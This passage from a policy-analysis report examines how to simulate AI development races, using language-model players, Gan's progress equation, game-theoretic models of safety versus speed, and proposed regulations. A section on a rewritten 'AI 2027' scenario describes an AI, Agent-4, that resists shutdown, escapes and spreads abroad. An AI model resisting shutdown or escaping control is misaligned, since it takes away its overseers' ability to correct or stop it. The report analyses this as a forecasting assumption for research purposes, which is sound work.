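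An analyst could add a progress model such as Gan's equation from the previous section. The labs can already buy computing power, which would supply K. They don't yet decide how much of it to spend on research, so each lab would also have to choose a research share, x, every turn. The program would then update each lab's capability, tell the labs the new values, and record when the first lab crosses the threshold. A law could cap x, and the program would enforce the cap. The juries should have no influence on capability, because otherwise the date would depend partly on three language models' opinions of how a lab behaved.

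The rules for how computing power grows would also need to change. Each country now gains a fixed amount a year unless its labs speed up construction, and the world total is capped at 5,000 units. In Gan's equation, a cut in research causes nearly twice the delay if computing power stops growing, so keeping the cap could exaggerate the effect of a law.

Annual turns are also too long. Even if the program updated capability every month, the labs could respond to a new law or a rival's advance only once a year, and a delay of a few months would be over by then. Monthly turns would solve this, but the labs would have to make many more decisions. Four labs make 12 decisions in a three-year game with annual turns, and 480 in a ten-year game with monthly turns.

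### Do language models play like people?

This work is worthwhile only if we can learn something about real labs' decisions from the models' decisions. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers have had people and language models play the same games.

In *Human vs. Machine*, an early comparison of human and simulated players, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions in each game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models did not match the experts more closely. When the models simulated the teams' discussions, the players kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing players as pacifists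 or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Two 2026 studies are closer to this report's subject. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they tied.

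Playing Unsafe put a company at risk of losing everything, but only if it won or tied. For a company that had played Unsafe throughout, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For one that had played Unsafe half the time, it was half that.

The rules are simple enough to show what game theory predicts. Suppose your rival always plays Unsafe. These are your expected earnings from three possible strategies:

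| Your strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe first, then copy your rival | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Safe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If you also play Unsafe throughout, you tie and collect half the prize plus 2 points a round, for a total of 68 points. You then have a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing them all. If you play Safe once and copy your rival afterwards, you finish half a step behind. You win no prize, but you avoid the risk and keep the points you earned each round. At 90%, narrowly losing the race is better than tying, so a race in which both companies always play Unsafe is no longer stable.

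Fernández Domingos and Han built this logic into an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. With its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99.2% of the time when the risk is 10%, 98.0% when it is 60% and 1.9% when it is 90%.

People didn't behave this way in the experiment. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. They had expected people to play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, but found practically no difference. To fit the data, they had to make copying in the model much less reliable. A player almost always switches to a strategy that earns 20 points more at the main settings, but does so only 55% of the time at the best-fitting settings. An equilibrium simulation of this game would therefore predict a large effect if a regulator raised the penalty for unsafe development from 60% to 90%,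 although no such effect appeared among the people who played it.

The researchers then looked for what did predict people's choices. The odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, since that effect was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had also registered a model in advance that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, even the link with the rival's last move was about half as strong and no longer significant at the 5% level.

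*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested seven language models on the same game. It compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often some of the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. A statistical model also predicted each player's next move from five facts about the race, and the last column shows how much of that prediction depended on the rival's last move.

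| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time.

Of the possible substitutes for people, GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to them on average, within two points of the human rate, but its choices hardly depended on what its rival did. It might therefore look convincing in the baseline but give the wrong answer when an analyst adds a reckless foreign competitor. Claude Sonnet 5 is much too cautious on average but responds to its rival about as much as people do, so it could be the better choice for studying that competitor's effect.

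Claude Opus 5's 43% is misleading because the model almost always played Unsafe at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Opus played both companies, so the rival's last move mostly revealed which version of the game they were in. Such an abrupt switch between risk levels looks more like the game-theoretic prediction than like human play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly reports that, in earlier research, language models often resemble people on average, but more capable ones behave more deterministically.

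The models also varied less than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If simulated labs vary less than real ones, the milestone dates will bunch together and make the forecast look more certain than it should.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) suggests that language models generally compute what a rational player would do and leave out the ways people depart from it. On this view, they can replace people only where those departures are small. This explanation fits Opus fairly well but is harder to reconcile with the rest of the results, since models that all computed the same rational answer shouldn't range from 17% to 83% on the same game.

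Personality instructions can now affect play too strongly, the opposite of the problem in 2024. In the race game, changing a sentence about an executive's appetite for risk moved Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preferences predicted almost nothing. Describing a simulated Chinese lab as bold may therefore determine how it plays. An audit of one small model raises a more basic doubt, because the model got the rules right but often failed to track the race.

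The human players are an imperfect standard. They were online volunteers playing for small stakes, and a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars might calculate more carefully. Still, the comparison shows that language models and people are not interchangeable, and that equilibrium reasoning doesn't describe either well.

### Which language model to use

Since the models differ so much, choosing one is an assumption about how labs behave. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, GPT-4o and Mistral Large each played a user deciding whether to trust an AI product, a developer deciding whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator deciding whether to enforce them. In one version, users could see the regulator's reputation and base their trust on it. In single-round games, this made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant. With Mistral Large, users withdrew their trust, and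 developers and regulators stopped cooperating. So whether publishing regulators' records looked like a good policy would depend on which model the analyst had used. The paper compares choosing a model to choosing a population for a human experiment.

Results from other simulations vary just as much with the choice of model. Fortune (2026) reported on a simulated society in which Claude's agents approved 98% of proposals and kept order, while Gemini's committed 683 crimes in 15 days. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. The United States acquired the island peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three of the eight models produced that outcome. An analyst using one of the other five might have concluded that a peaceful acquisition couldn't happen.

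The same model can play differently in different settings. In the nuclear crises that Payne simulated, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's share of wins rose from none to three quarters. Payne's design helped inspire Ghiberdic and Zoe L's. Payne's results suggest that in any simulated AI race with an announced final year, the deadline might affect the labs' behaviour more than the law under study does.

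Having each lab's own model play it makes differences between the labs harder to explain. If DeepSeek behaves differently from the American labs, the cause could be its situation in China or the habits of its model. Ghiberdic and Zoe L found that DeepSeek kept raising its transparency and democratic scores, against its assigned values, and could only speculate about why. Swapping models between roles would help separate the two explanations. There is also little reason to expect Claude to act like Anthropic's management, since Anthropic trained it to be a useful assistant, not to run the company.

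### Many players or one forecaster

An analyst could also ask a single model what all the actors would do, without role-play. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* compared the two approaches in September 2026, using PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. For 153 of the policies, language models predicted which of 34 groups, such as chipmakers and frontier labs, would be affected and whether those groups would gain or lose. A single prompt covering every group did better than separate agents that each played one group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on gains and losses with all three models tested. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the score by at most 0.02.

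This is good evidence against assuming that more agents make a better forecast, but weaker evidence about AI races. The three models, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are old. The answers counted as correct came from another language model's reading of expert analyses, not from what later happened to the groups. Predicting who gains from a policy is also a different task from predicting what rivals do to each other over several years.

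The best argument for using many players is that they can show how an outcome comes about, including who forms a coalition with whom. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses LLM agents this way to study theories of international relations, examining their private reasoning without claiming that they behave like real states. Simulations can also be useful without forecasting anything. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), researchers spent a year with a university's emergency planners, simulating a campus event with up to 13,000 agents. The simulations helped the planners with their work.

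In PolicyCast, agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other on a US programme to give researchers computing power. Both companies did take part in the actual programme, but they contributed separately. In a PolicyCast simulation of American chip export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both US and Chinese actors. When the researchers told agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 did. A simulated coalition is therefore worth checking against the record before anyone treats it as likely.

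The same study tested whether agents persuade each other. Agents took a particular action 5.8% of the time without any proposal from a partner, 35.5% of the time after a partner's full pitch, and 40.5% of the time when the researchers merely listed it as an option. The pitch may therefore have worked by mentioning the action rather than by persuading anyone. Similarly, adding "pause development" to a race simulator's fixed menu could make labs pause more often, even if nothing about their situation had changed.

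Each decision model fails in its own way, so an analyst can use one to check another. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* ran its economy once with language models and once with written rules, keeping the firms, the market and the random draws the same. The comparison is limited because a language model has no numerical preferences to match with those in a rule, even when both kinds of agent face the same environment. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about a different game.

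Language models can also help find responses that a written rule leaves out. If a model playing Alder put all its computing power into research just before the legal limit, the builder could add that response to the rule and rerun the race thousands of times. The builder would still have to guess how often real labs would rush like this, and in this race that guess can change the delay by up to six months.

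## Changing the number of labs

Suppose an analyst adds a third lab, Cedar, to the race between Alder and Birch. If Cedar starts level with Birch and follows the same written rule, the milestone stays in the sixth quarter. Alder already puts 80% of its computing power into research because it has a close rival, and one coin toss still decides every lab's luck. This version assumes that Cedar brings its own computing power, so it doesn't show that the number of labs never matters. If a regulator had created Cedar by breaking up Alder, Alder would have less computing power and the date would probably move.

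### Splitting, entry and catching up

"More competition" can mean at least three changes to a simulated race. In *splitting*, more labs share the same total compute. In *entry*, new labs bring their own compute. In *catching up*, the number of labs stays the same but the followers get closer to the leader.

Gan's equation for AI progress can be used to estimate a date for each case. If two evenly matched labs have 100 units of compute each and spend half of it on research, both take 18 months to get from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. If four labs share the same 200 units, each has 50. Halving a lab's compute has the same effect as halving its research share, so all four take 22.1 months. If two new labs enter with 100 units each, all four still take 18 months. A newcomer would have to be bigger than the existing labs to bring the date forward. One with 200 units would take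 14.4 months.

Adding labs can also bring the milestone date forward through luck, because the date depends on which lab gets there first. Suppose each lab is equally likely to reach the milestone three months early, on time or three months late, independently of the others. The probability that at least one lab is early is 56% with two labs and 80% with four.

| Race | Compute of each lab | First arrival without luck | Average first arrival with luck |
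|---|---|---|---|
| Two level labs | 100, 100 | 18.0 months | 16.7 months |
| Splitting | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 22.1 months | 19.7 months |
| Entry | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 18.0 months | 15.6 months |
| Two unequal labs | 100, 50 | 18.0 months | 17.8 months |

Splitting delays the milestone by three or four months, while entry brings it forward by about a month or doesn't change it. The last row shows what happens when the smaller lab catches up. If it grows from 50 units to 100, the average first arrival comes about a month earlier, although there are still only two labs. If it instead takes 25 units from its rival, so that both have 75, the average first arrival comes half a month later.

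These figures assume that each lab's luck is independent. If labs share the same luck, as Alder and Birch do, extra labs don't improve the odds of an early arrival. The figures also assume that labs learn nothing from each other. If every lab published its findings immediately and no two labs duplicated any work, the 200 units would act like one large lab and reach the milestone in 14.4 months, whether they were split between two labs or four.

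### How labs respond to more rivals

The examples so far assume that every lab spends half its compute on research, but labs might spend more if they had more rivals. If the four labs with 50 units each raised their research share to 95%, keeping 5% for safety, they would reach the milestone after 18.3 months, and splitting would delay it by only about a week. With luck included, the first lab would arrive after 15.9 months on average, earlier than with the original two labs. So how labs respond to more rivals can determine whether splitting delays the milestone or brings it forward. There are several formal models of this response.

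An early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016), is about safety rather than dates. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. The teams' *enmity*, e, is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. Adding a team adds one more draw from the same range and leaves enmity unchanged.

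When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to the team's decision only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n with n teams, so more rivals make the cut more attractive. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

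Adding teams can instead lower the probability of disaster if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 56% probability of disaster with two teams and 72% with five. If μ is 5, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, the probability falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how far a new team would move the milestone date. An analyst could use it to set how much labs spend on safety, but would first have to decide what each lab knows.

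*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed total is split among more firms, they shift resources towards speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. In the worked example, by contrast, the labs didn't change their behaviour, and splitting delayed the milestone by 4.1 months. The two calculations also differ in how the labs' efforts combine. Total speed counts the efforts of all the firms together, whereas in Gan's equation each lab has to do all the research on its own compute. Anyone building a simulator has to choose between these assumptions, and the choice may determine whether splitting brings the milestone forward or delays it.

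Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. Entry combines this change with splitting, since it increases both the number of firms and the industry's total resources. Both changes speed up development in the model, so entry does too.

The effect of extra resources on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical market size. Firms expect to benefit from AGI below that size, while above it they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. With few firms, more computing power can make AGI safer, because firms spend part of it on safety. Extra resources bring AGI sooner both above and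 below the critical size, so the arrival date alone would not show this difference in risk.

### Why a third lab speeds up Gan's race

Gan studied what happens when new labs enter the race. Each new lab has its own compute and technology, and the existing labs keep theirs. Chance does not affect the arrival dates, so a new lab can change them only by changing how much research the labs choose to do.

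Each lab picks one research share for the whole race. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, so it raises the *hazard*, the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. But the lab also gets its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25% a month, and is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard over the race by enough. Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. With N labs, it is

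Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its research adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. A higher hurdle means that labs do more research and arrive sooner.

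The table shows the hurdle under two assumptions about danger. The research shares and arrival dates come from Gan's main version, in which the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs.

| Labs | Hurdle, fixed total hazard | Research share | Arrival | Hurdle, fixed hazard per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18.0 months | 8.3% a month |
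| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 8.0% a month |
| 5 | 12.5% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 7.5% a month |

Gan set κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research, so the row for three labs is an input. The other rows follow from that choice of κ. Adding a fifth lab doesn't change the date because four labs already do as much research as the model allows after reserving 5% of compute for safety.

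Keeping the total hazard fixed means that each new lab makes every other lab's AI less dangerous, which is hard to justify as realistic. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, but also tries keeping the danger from each lab's AI the same. In that case, the hurdle peaks at three labs. A fourth lab makes the others do slightly less research, so the milestone comes later, although total risk still rises because there are more sources of danger. The finding that more labs make each lab race harder therefore depends on an assumption about danger that nobody can yet check.

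The effect of adding a third lab depends partly on how hard two labs already race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Under certain conditions on risk and discounting, the only equilibrium outcome is for both to race at full speed forever, so a third firm could not make them go any faster. In Gan's model, where two labs hold back, a third brings the milestone forward by almost ten months.

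Gan also considers what happens if labs publish all their capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed, and each lab takes account of all the hazard its research adds. Three labs then take 69 months instead of 18. In the worked example, complete sharing brought the milestone forward because the labs' research was added together. Gan averages the research instead, so sharing changes the labs' incentives but doesn't give them more results to build on. A simulator of labs that share findings must include both effects, and either could be larger. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, which would restore some of the reward for speed.

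### Leaders and followers

The labs in Gan's main results are identical and never revise their research share, so none can react to falling behind. Economists studied such reactions decades ago in models of patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. In many early models, a firm's chance of success depended only on its current spending. As Doraszelski (2003) explains, the knowledge a firm had already built up did not affect its current efforts. No firm could be ahead of another, so analysts could not vary the gap between them.

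When past research counts toward winning the race, the gaps between labs matter a great deal. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower that can't jump ahead of the leader doesn't compete, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A new lab that is one month behind and can't overtake the leader might therefore give up and have no effect on the race, while a lab that is just as far behind but can overtake would keep the leader under pressure. An analyst who reports only that a third lab joined leaves out whether that lab can overtake the leader, which determines its effect on the race.

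Language models' choices sometimes depend on their position in the race too. In the idealised race from the previous section, played by three to five companies, *Humans Are More Diverse* found that GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position.

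Unsafe development moves a company forward faster, so companies that were already reckless are more likely to be in the lead. A correlation between leading and recklessness therefore doesn't show that leading makes a bold company more reckless. An analyst can avoid this problem by assigning the starting gaps at random.

### Races between three, four and five language models

The same study provides some of the few results on how the number of competitors affects races between language models. It ran 180 races, ten for each combination of model, group size and level of risk. In each race, copies of one model played all the companies. The table shows how often the companies chose Unsafe development.

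| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The share of Unsafe moves did not steadily rise or fall with group size for either model. Group size also affected speed less than it affected that share, because an Unsafe move is only 50% longer than a Safe one. GPT-5-nano's companies averaged 1.08 steps a round in groups of three and 1.13 in groups of four, a difference of 5%. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5.4-nano made the companies 27% to 31% faster, depending on group size.

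Even the 5% may have little to do with the number of rivals, because the payoffs changed with group size. If every company plays Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. The prompts also got longer as groups grew, so the researchers don't claim to have measured the effect of group size. GPT-5.4-nano's jump in Unsafe play, from 54% in the two-company races to 84% in groups of three, can't be attributed to the third company either, because the two-company races used different payoffs and weren't designed for that comparison.

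### A scenario that changed two things at once

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project rewrote *AI 2027* so that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, the AI suspected of working against it, but in the new story Agent-4 escapes and spreads to other countries. The crisis ends in an arms control treaty and a secret deal that leaves misaligned AIs with three quarters of space. The author was surprised by how similar this outcome was to the slowdown ending, given how different the earlier events were.

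The scenario doesn't show that the two extra rivals caused the new course of events, because it also assumes that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, comments that Agent-4's failure to resist was a flaw in the original ending, so a realistic version with one dominant lab might have gone the same way. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive. To separate the effects of the two main changes, the project would need two more scenarios, one with three close labs and an Agent-4 that doesn't resist, and one with a single dominant lab and an Agent-4 that does.

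In the formal models, rivals push each other to cut safety, but the scenario gives this little weight. OpenBrain already spent only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*, so the scenario's author saw little left to cut. Adding labs matters mainly for two other reasons. Companies release powerful AI sooner to win customers, which alarms the public and the government, and having more AIs raises the chance that at least one is aligned. A game in which labs choose only a research share would miss both effects.

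The number of labs also changes during the story. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October 2027, and in November the President has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to the merged company. These changes take the industry from three close competitors to one dominant lab in about a month. In a simulator that allows mergers, the analyst controls only the starting number of labs, so should report how many remain when the first one reaches the milestone.

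### How to specify the input

"Four labs instead of two" doesn't describe an experiment that someone else could repeat. The analyst should state four things for every version of the race:

- the total compute of all the labs, and whether it grows when a lab is added
- how that compute is distributed among them
- how far each lab starts behind the leader, and whether it can overtake
- which findings spill over from one lab to another, and how quickly

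To isolate the effect of changing one of these, an analyst should keep the other three fixed where possible. In the worked example, a complete description of the split would be "200 units of compute shared equally among four labs instead of two, all starting level, with no spillovers". Anyone using Gan's equation and the same research share could then reproduce the 4.1-month delay.

The description also shows which policy the result might apply to. Breaking up a large company splits its existing compute, while creating a public lab with its own data centre adds a lab with its own compute. Requiring labs to publish their findings changes what knowledge spills over between them, even if the number of labs stays the same.

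## Changing the strength of regulation

The law in the race between Alder and Birch was a single percentage, which an analyst could lower to make the law stricter. Most real proposals can't be compared on a single scale. Even "pacing", the word that lab employees used in July, is vague and could cover many measures, as IFP points out. An analyst therefore learns more by treating each kind of rule as a separate input and tracing which quantity it changes. If the analyst instead scored each law from 0 to 10 for strictness and plotted the milestone date against the score, a demanding audit and a tight limit on research might both score 7, even though only the limit would change anything in Gan's equation for AI progress.

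### What each rule changes

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four rules for American labs, starting with the easiest to carry out:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could, for example, make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, which discourages them from using it to advance capabilities. Only 5% of compute remains for everything else.
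3. A limit on how capable an AI can be if a company uses it for AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The table uses Gan's equation to estimate the effect of several such rules on a lab that would otherwise take 18 months to get from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

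| Rule | Quantity it changes | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | none | 18.0 months |
| Twelve-month pause at the start | research share, to zero for a year | 23.2 months |
| Research limited to 5% of compute | research share | 33.1 months |
| AI researchers at least nine months old | AI's help with research | 25.3 months |
| No AI researcher better than the first automated coder | AI's help with research | 30.1 months |
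| At least 25% of compute for safety, nothing reserved for customers | research share, which rises to 75% | 15.8 months |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | none | 18.0 months |

A year's pause delays the milestone by only five months because the lab's compute keeps growing and it resumes with twice the research capacity. If the pause begins in month 15, when the lab is about halfway to the milestone, the delay is 10.6 months. If the lab also stops adding chips during the pause, the delay is the full twelve months.

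The delay from limiting AI researchers depends on how much AI speeds up research, and there would be no delay if AI gave no help. In the nine-month row, the lab is assumed to keep its initial level of AI help for the first nine months. The delay from the 5% limit doesn't depend on AI's help, because that limit applies throughout.

The safety minimum brings the milestone forward by about two months. When Gan required every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the race became less dangerous, and the labs responded by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. They took the extra compute from customers, who contribute nothing to a lab's payoff in this model. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they might behave differently. AI Futures Project's proposal prevents this response by also reserving 70% of compute for customers.

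Adding the limit on risk to the table would require a model of the danger from AI. In Gan's calibration, each of three racing labs adds about 2.6% a month to the risk of catastrophe on average, and about 12% a month near the end of the race. A 1% limit would therefore slow the labs most at that stage. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured.

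The 15-month delay from the 5% limit is also uncertain. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests adjusting the minimum shares as the government measures AI capabilities, so a simulator would need the adjustment rule as well as the starting percentages. The delay also depends on the progress model. Going from 50% to 5% is a tenfold cut, and *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, estimated the effect of such a cut with a modified AI Futures Model. With compute frozen at the lower level, progress was about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Gan's equation with frozen compute gives a factor of 3.2. If the race takes 18 months without the cut, it would take 108 months with the cut under the modified model and 57 under Gan's equation. The modified model gives a larger slowdown because the cut also shrinks the training runs in which a lab applies its discoveries.

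### Laws that require disclosure

The laws that American states have passed so far differ considerably from these proposals. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, and the law includes no "kill switch" or fixed testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

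Neither law limits compute or research, so a simulator based on Gan's equation will show no delay from either. Because the simulator gives the laws no way to affect the date, this result isn't evidence about their actual effect. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited", and the groundwork it lays for later regulation may matter more than its immediate effect. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says the law aims to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology.

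An analyst could model the effect of a reporting law by letting incident reports bring later rules forward. In Gan's equation, a 5% limit on research delays the milestone by 15.1 months if it starts immediately and by 8.5 months if it starts a year later. A reporting law that persuaded legislators to impose the limit immediately instead of a year later would therefore add 6.6 months to the delay. The analyst would have to guess how likely legislators are to respond that way.

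### When a safety rule helps and when it harms

In these calculations, a rule directly limits what labs do. Many laws instead make unsafe behaviour less profitable and leave the decision to the lab. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an influential model of this decision. Two labs need W rounds of work to win a large prize, B. A safe lab pays a cost, c, in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe lab avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Labs tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

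When the prize is large and close, everything else hardly matters, and two comparisons determine the result:

- **Is safety better for the labs as a group?** Two unsafe labs win the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for both if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is above 1 − 1/s.
- **Will labs choose safety?** An unsafe lab that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. If a lab is equally likely to meet either kind, playing unsafe earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as playing safe. Safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

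If unsafe labs are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the labs together | What labs end up doing | A rule that enforces safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Does harm |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Is unnecessary |

The model counts time in rounds, which can be converted to months. If an unsafe race takes 18 months, a safe one takes 27. Enforcing safety therefore delays the milestone by nine months both at a 20% risk, where the rule does harm, and at a 60% risk, where it helps. The date alone therefore doesn't show whether a rule is useful or harmful. At a 90% risk, the labs already play safe, so the rule causes no delay.

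The model counts only the developers' gains and losses, so "harm" here means harm to developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which labs share the damage from a disaster, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. Counting damage to the public would make safety worthwhile at lower risks, so the range in which a rule does harm would shrink.

Catching unsafe labs more often may not help. In the model, a lab that is caught loses its income for that round. In a 100-round race for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 a round and ordinary income only 4, so labs hardly care about losing that income. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so detection matters a great deal. Labs in such a long race can become too cautious, and weaker monitoring can then make them better off. More inspections could therefore do nothing if a simulation's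 milestone is near, but hold back useful innovation if it is distant.

A penalty that slows an unsafe lab works better in a short race, since speed decides who wins. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe labs slow unsafe rivals or speed up other safe labs, though doing either slows their own progress. Slowing rivals usually reduced unsafe play more, but very efficient penalties also suppressed it where risk was low and speed was beneficial. Rewards avoided that problem. Penalties could delay the milestone by slowing labs, while rewards could bring it forward by speeding up safe ones. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers another solution, letting labs choose whether to pledge safety and punishing only those that break their pledge.

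The thresholds also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that unsafe play became much less common when a few firms competed with many others and most firms competed with only a few. Arranging the firms in a regular grid made almost no difference. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development.

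The evidence from actual players casts more doubt on the model. The model has an upper threshold at a risk of 78%, but people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved about the same at 60% and 90%. In a pilot reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a small Qwen model never played unsafe at any of the three risk levels when the prompt described a technology race. With the same rules but other stories, it played unsafe up to about a third of the time. If an analyst represents a law as a higher risk of losing everything, the wording of the prompt may affect a simulated lab's behavior more than the law does.

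### Why a weak rule can be worse than none

In all these models, each lab is responsible for its own safety. In practice, one company often builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a use such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety only for the second company.

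In the simplest example, suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.19. Suppose the regulator then requires the adapting company to reach 0.40. If the model's builder adds nothing, the adapting company must add all 0.40 itself, and it still makes a small profit. The builder's earnings rise to 0.20 because it no longer pays for safety, while the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

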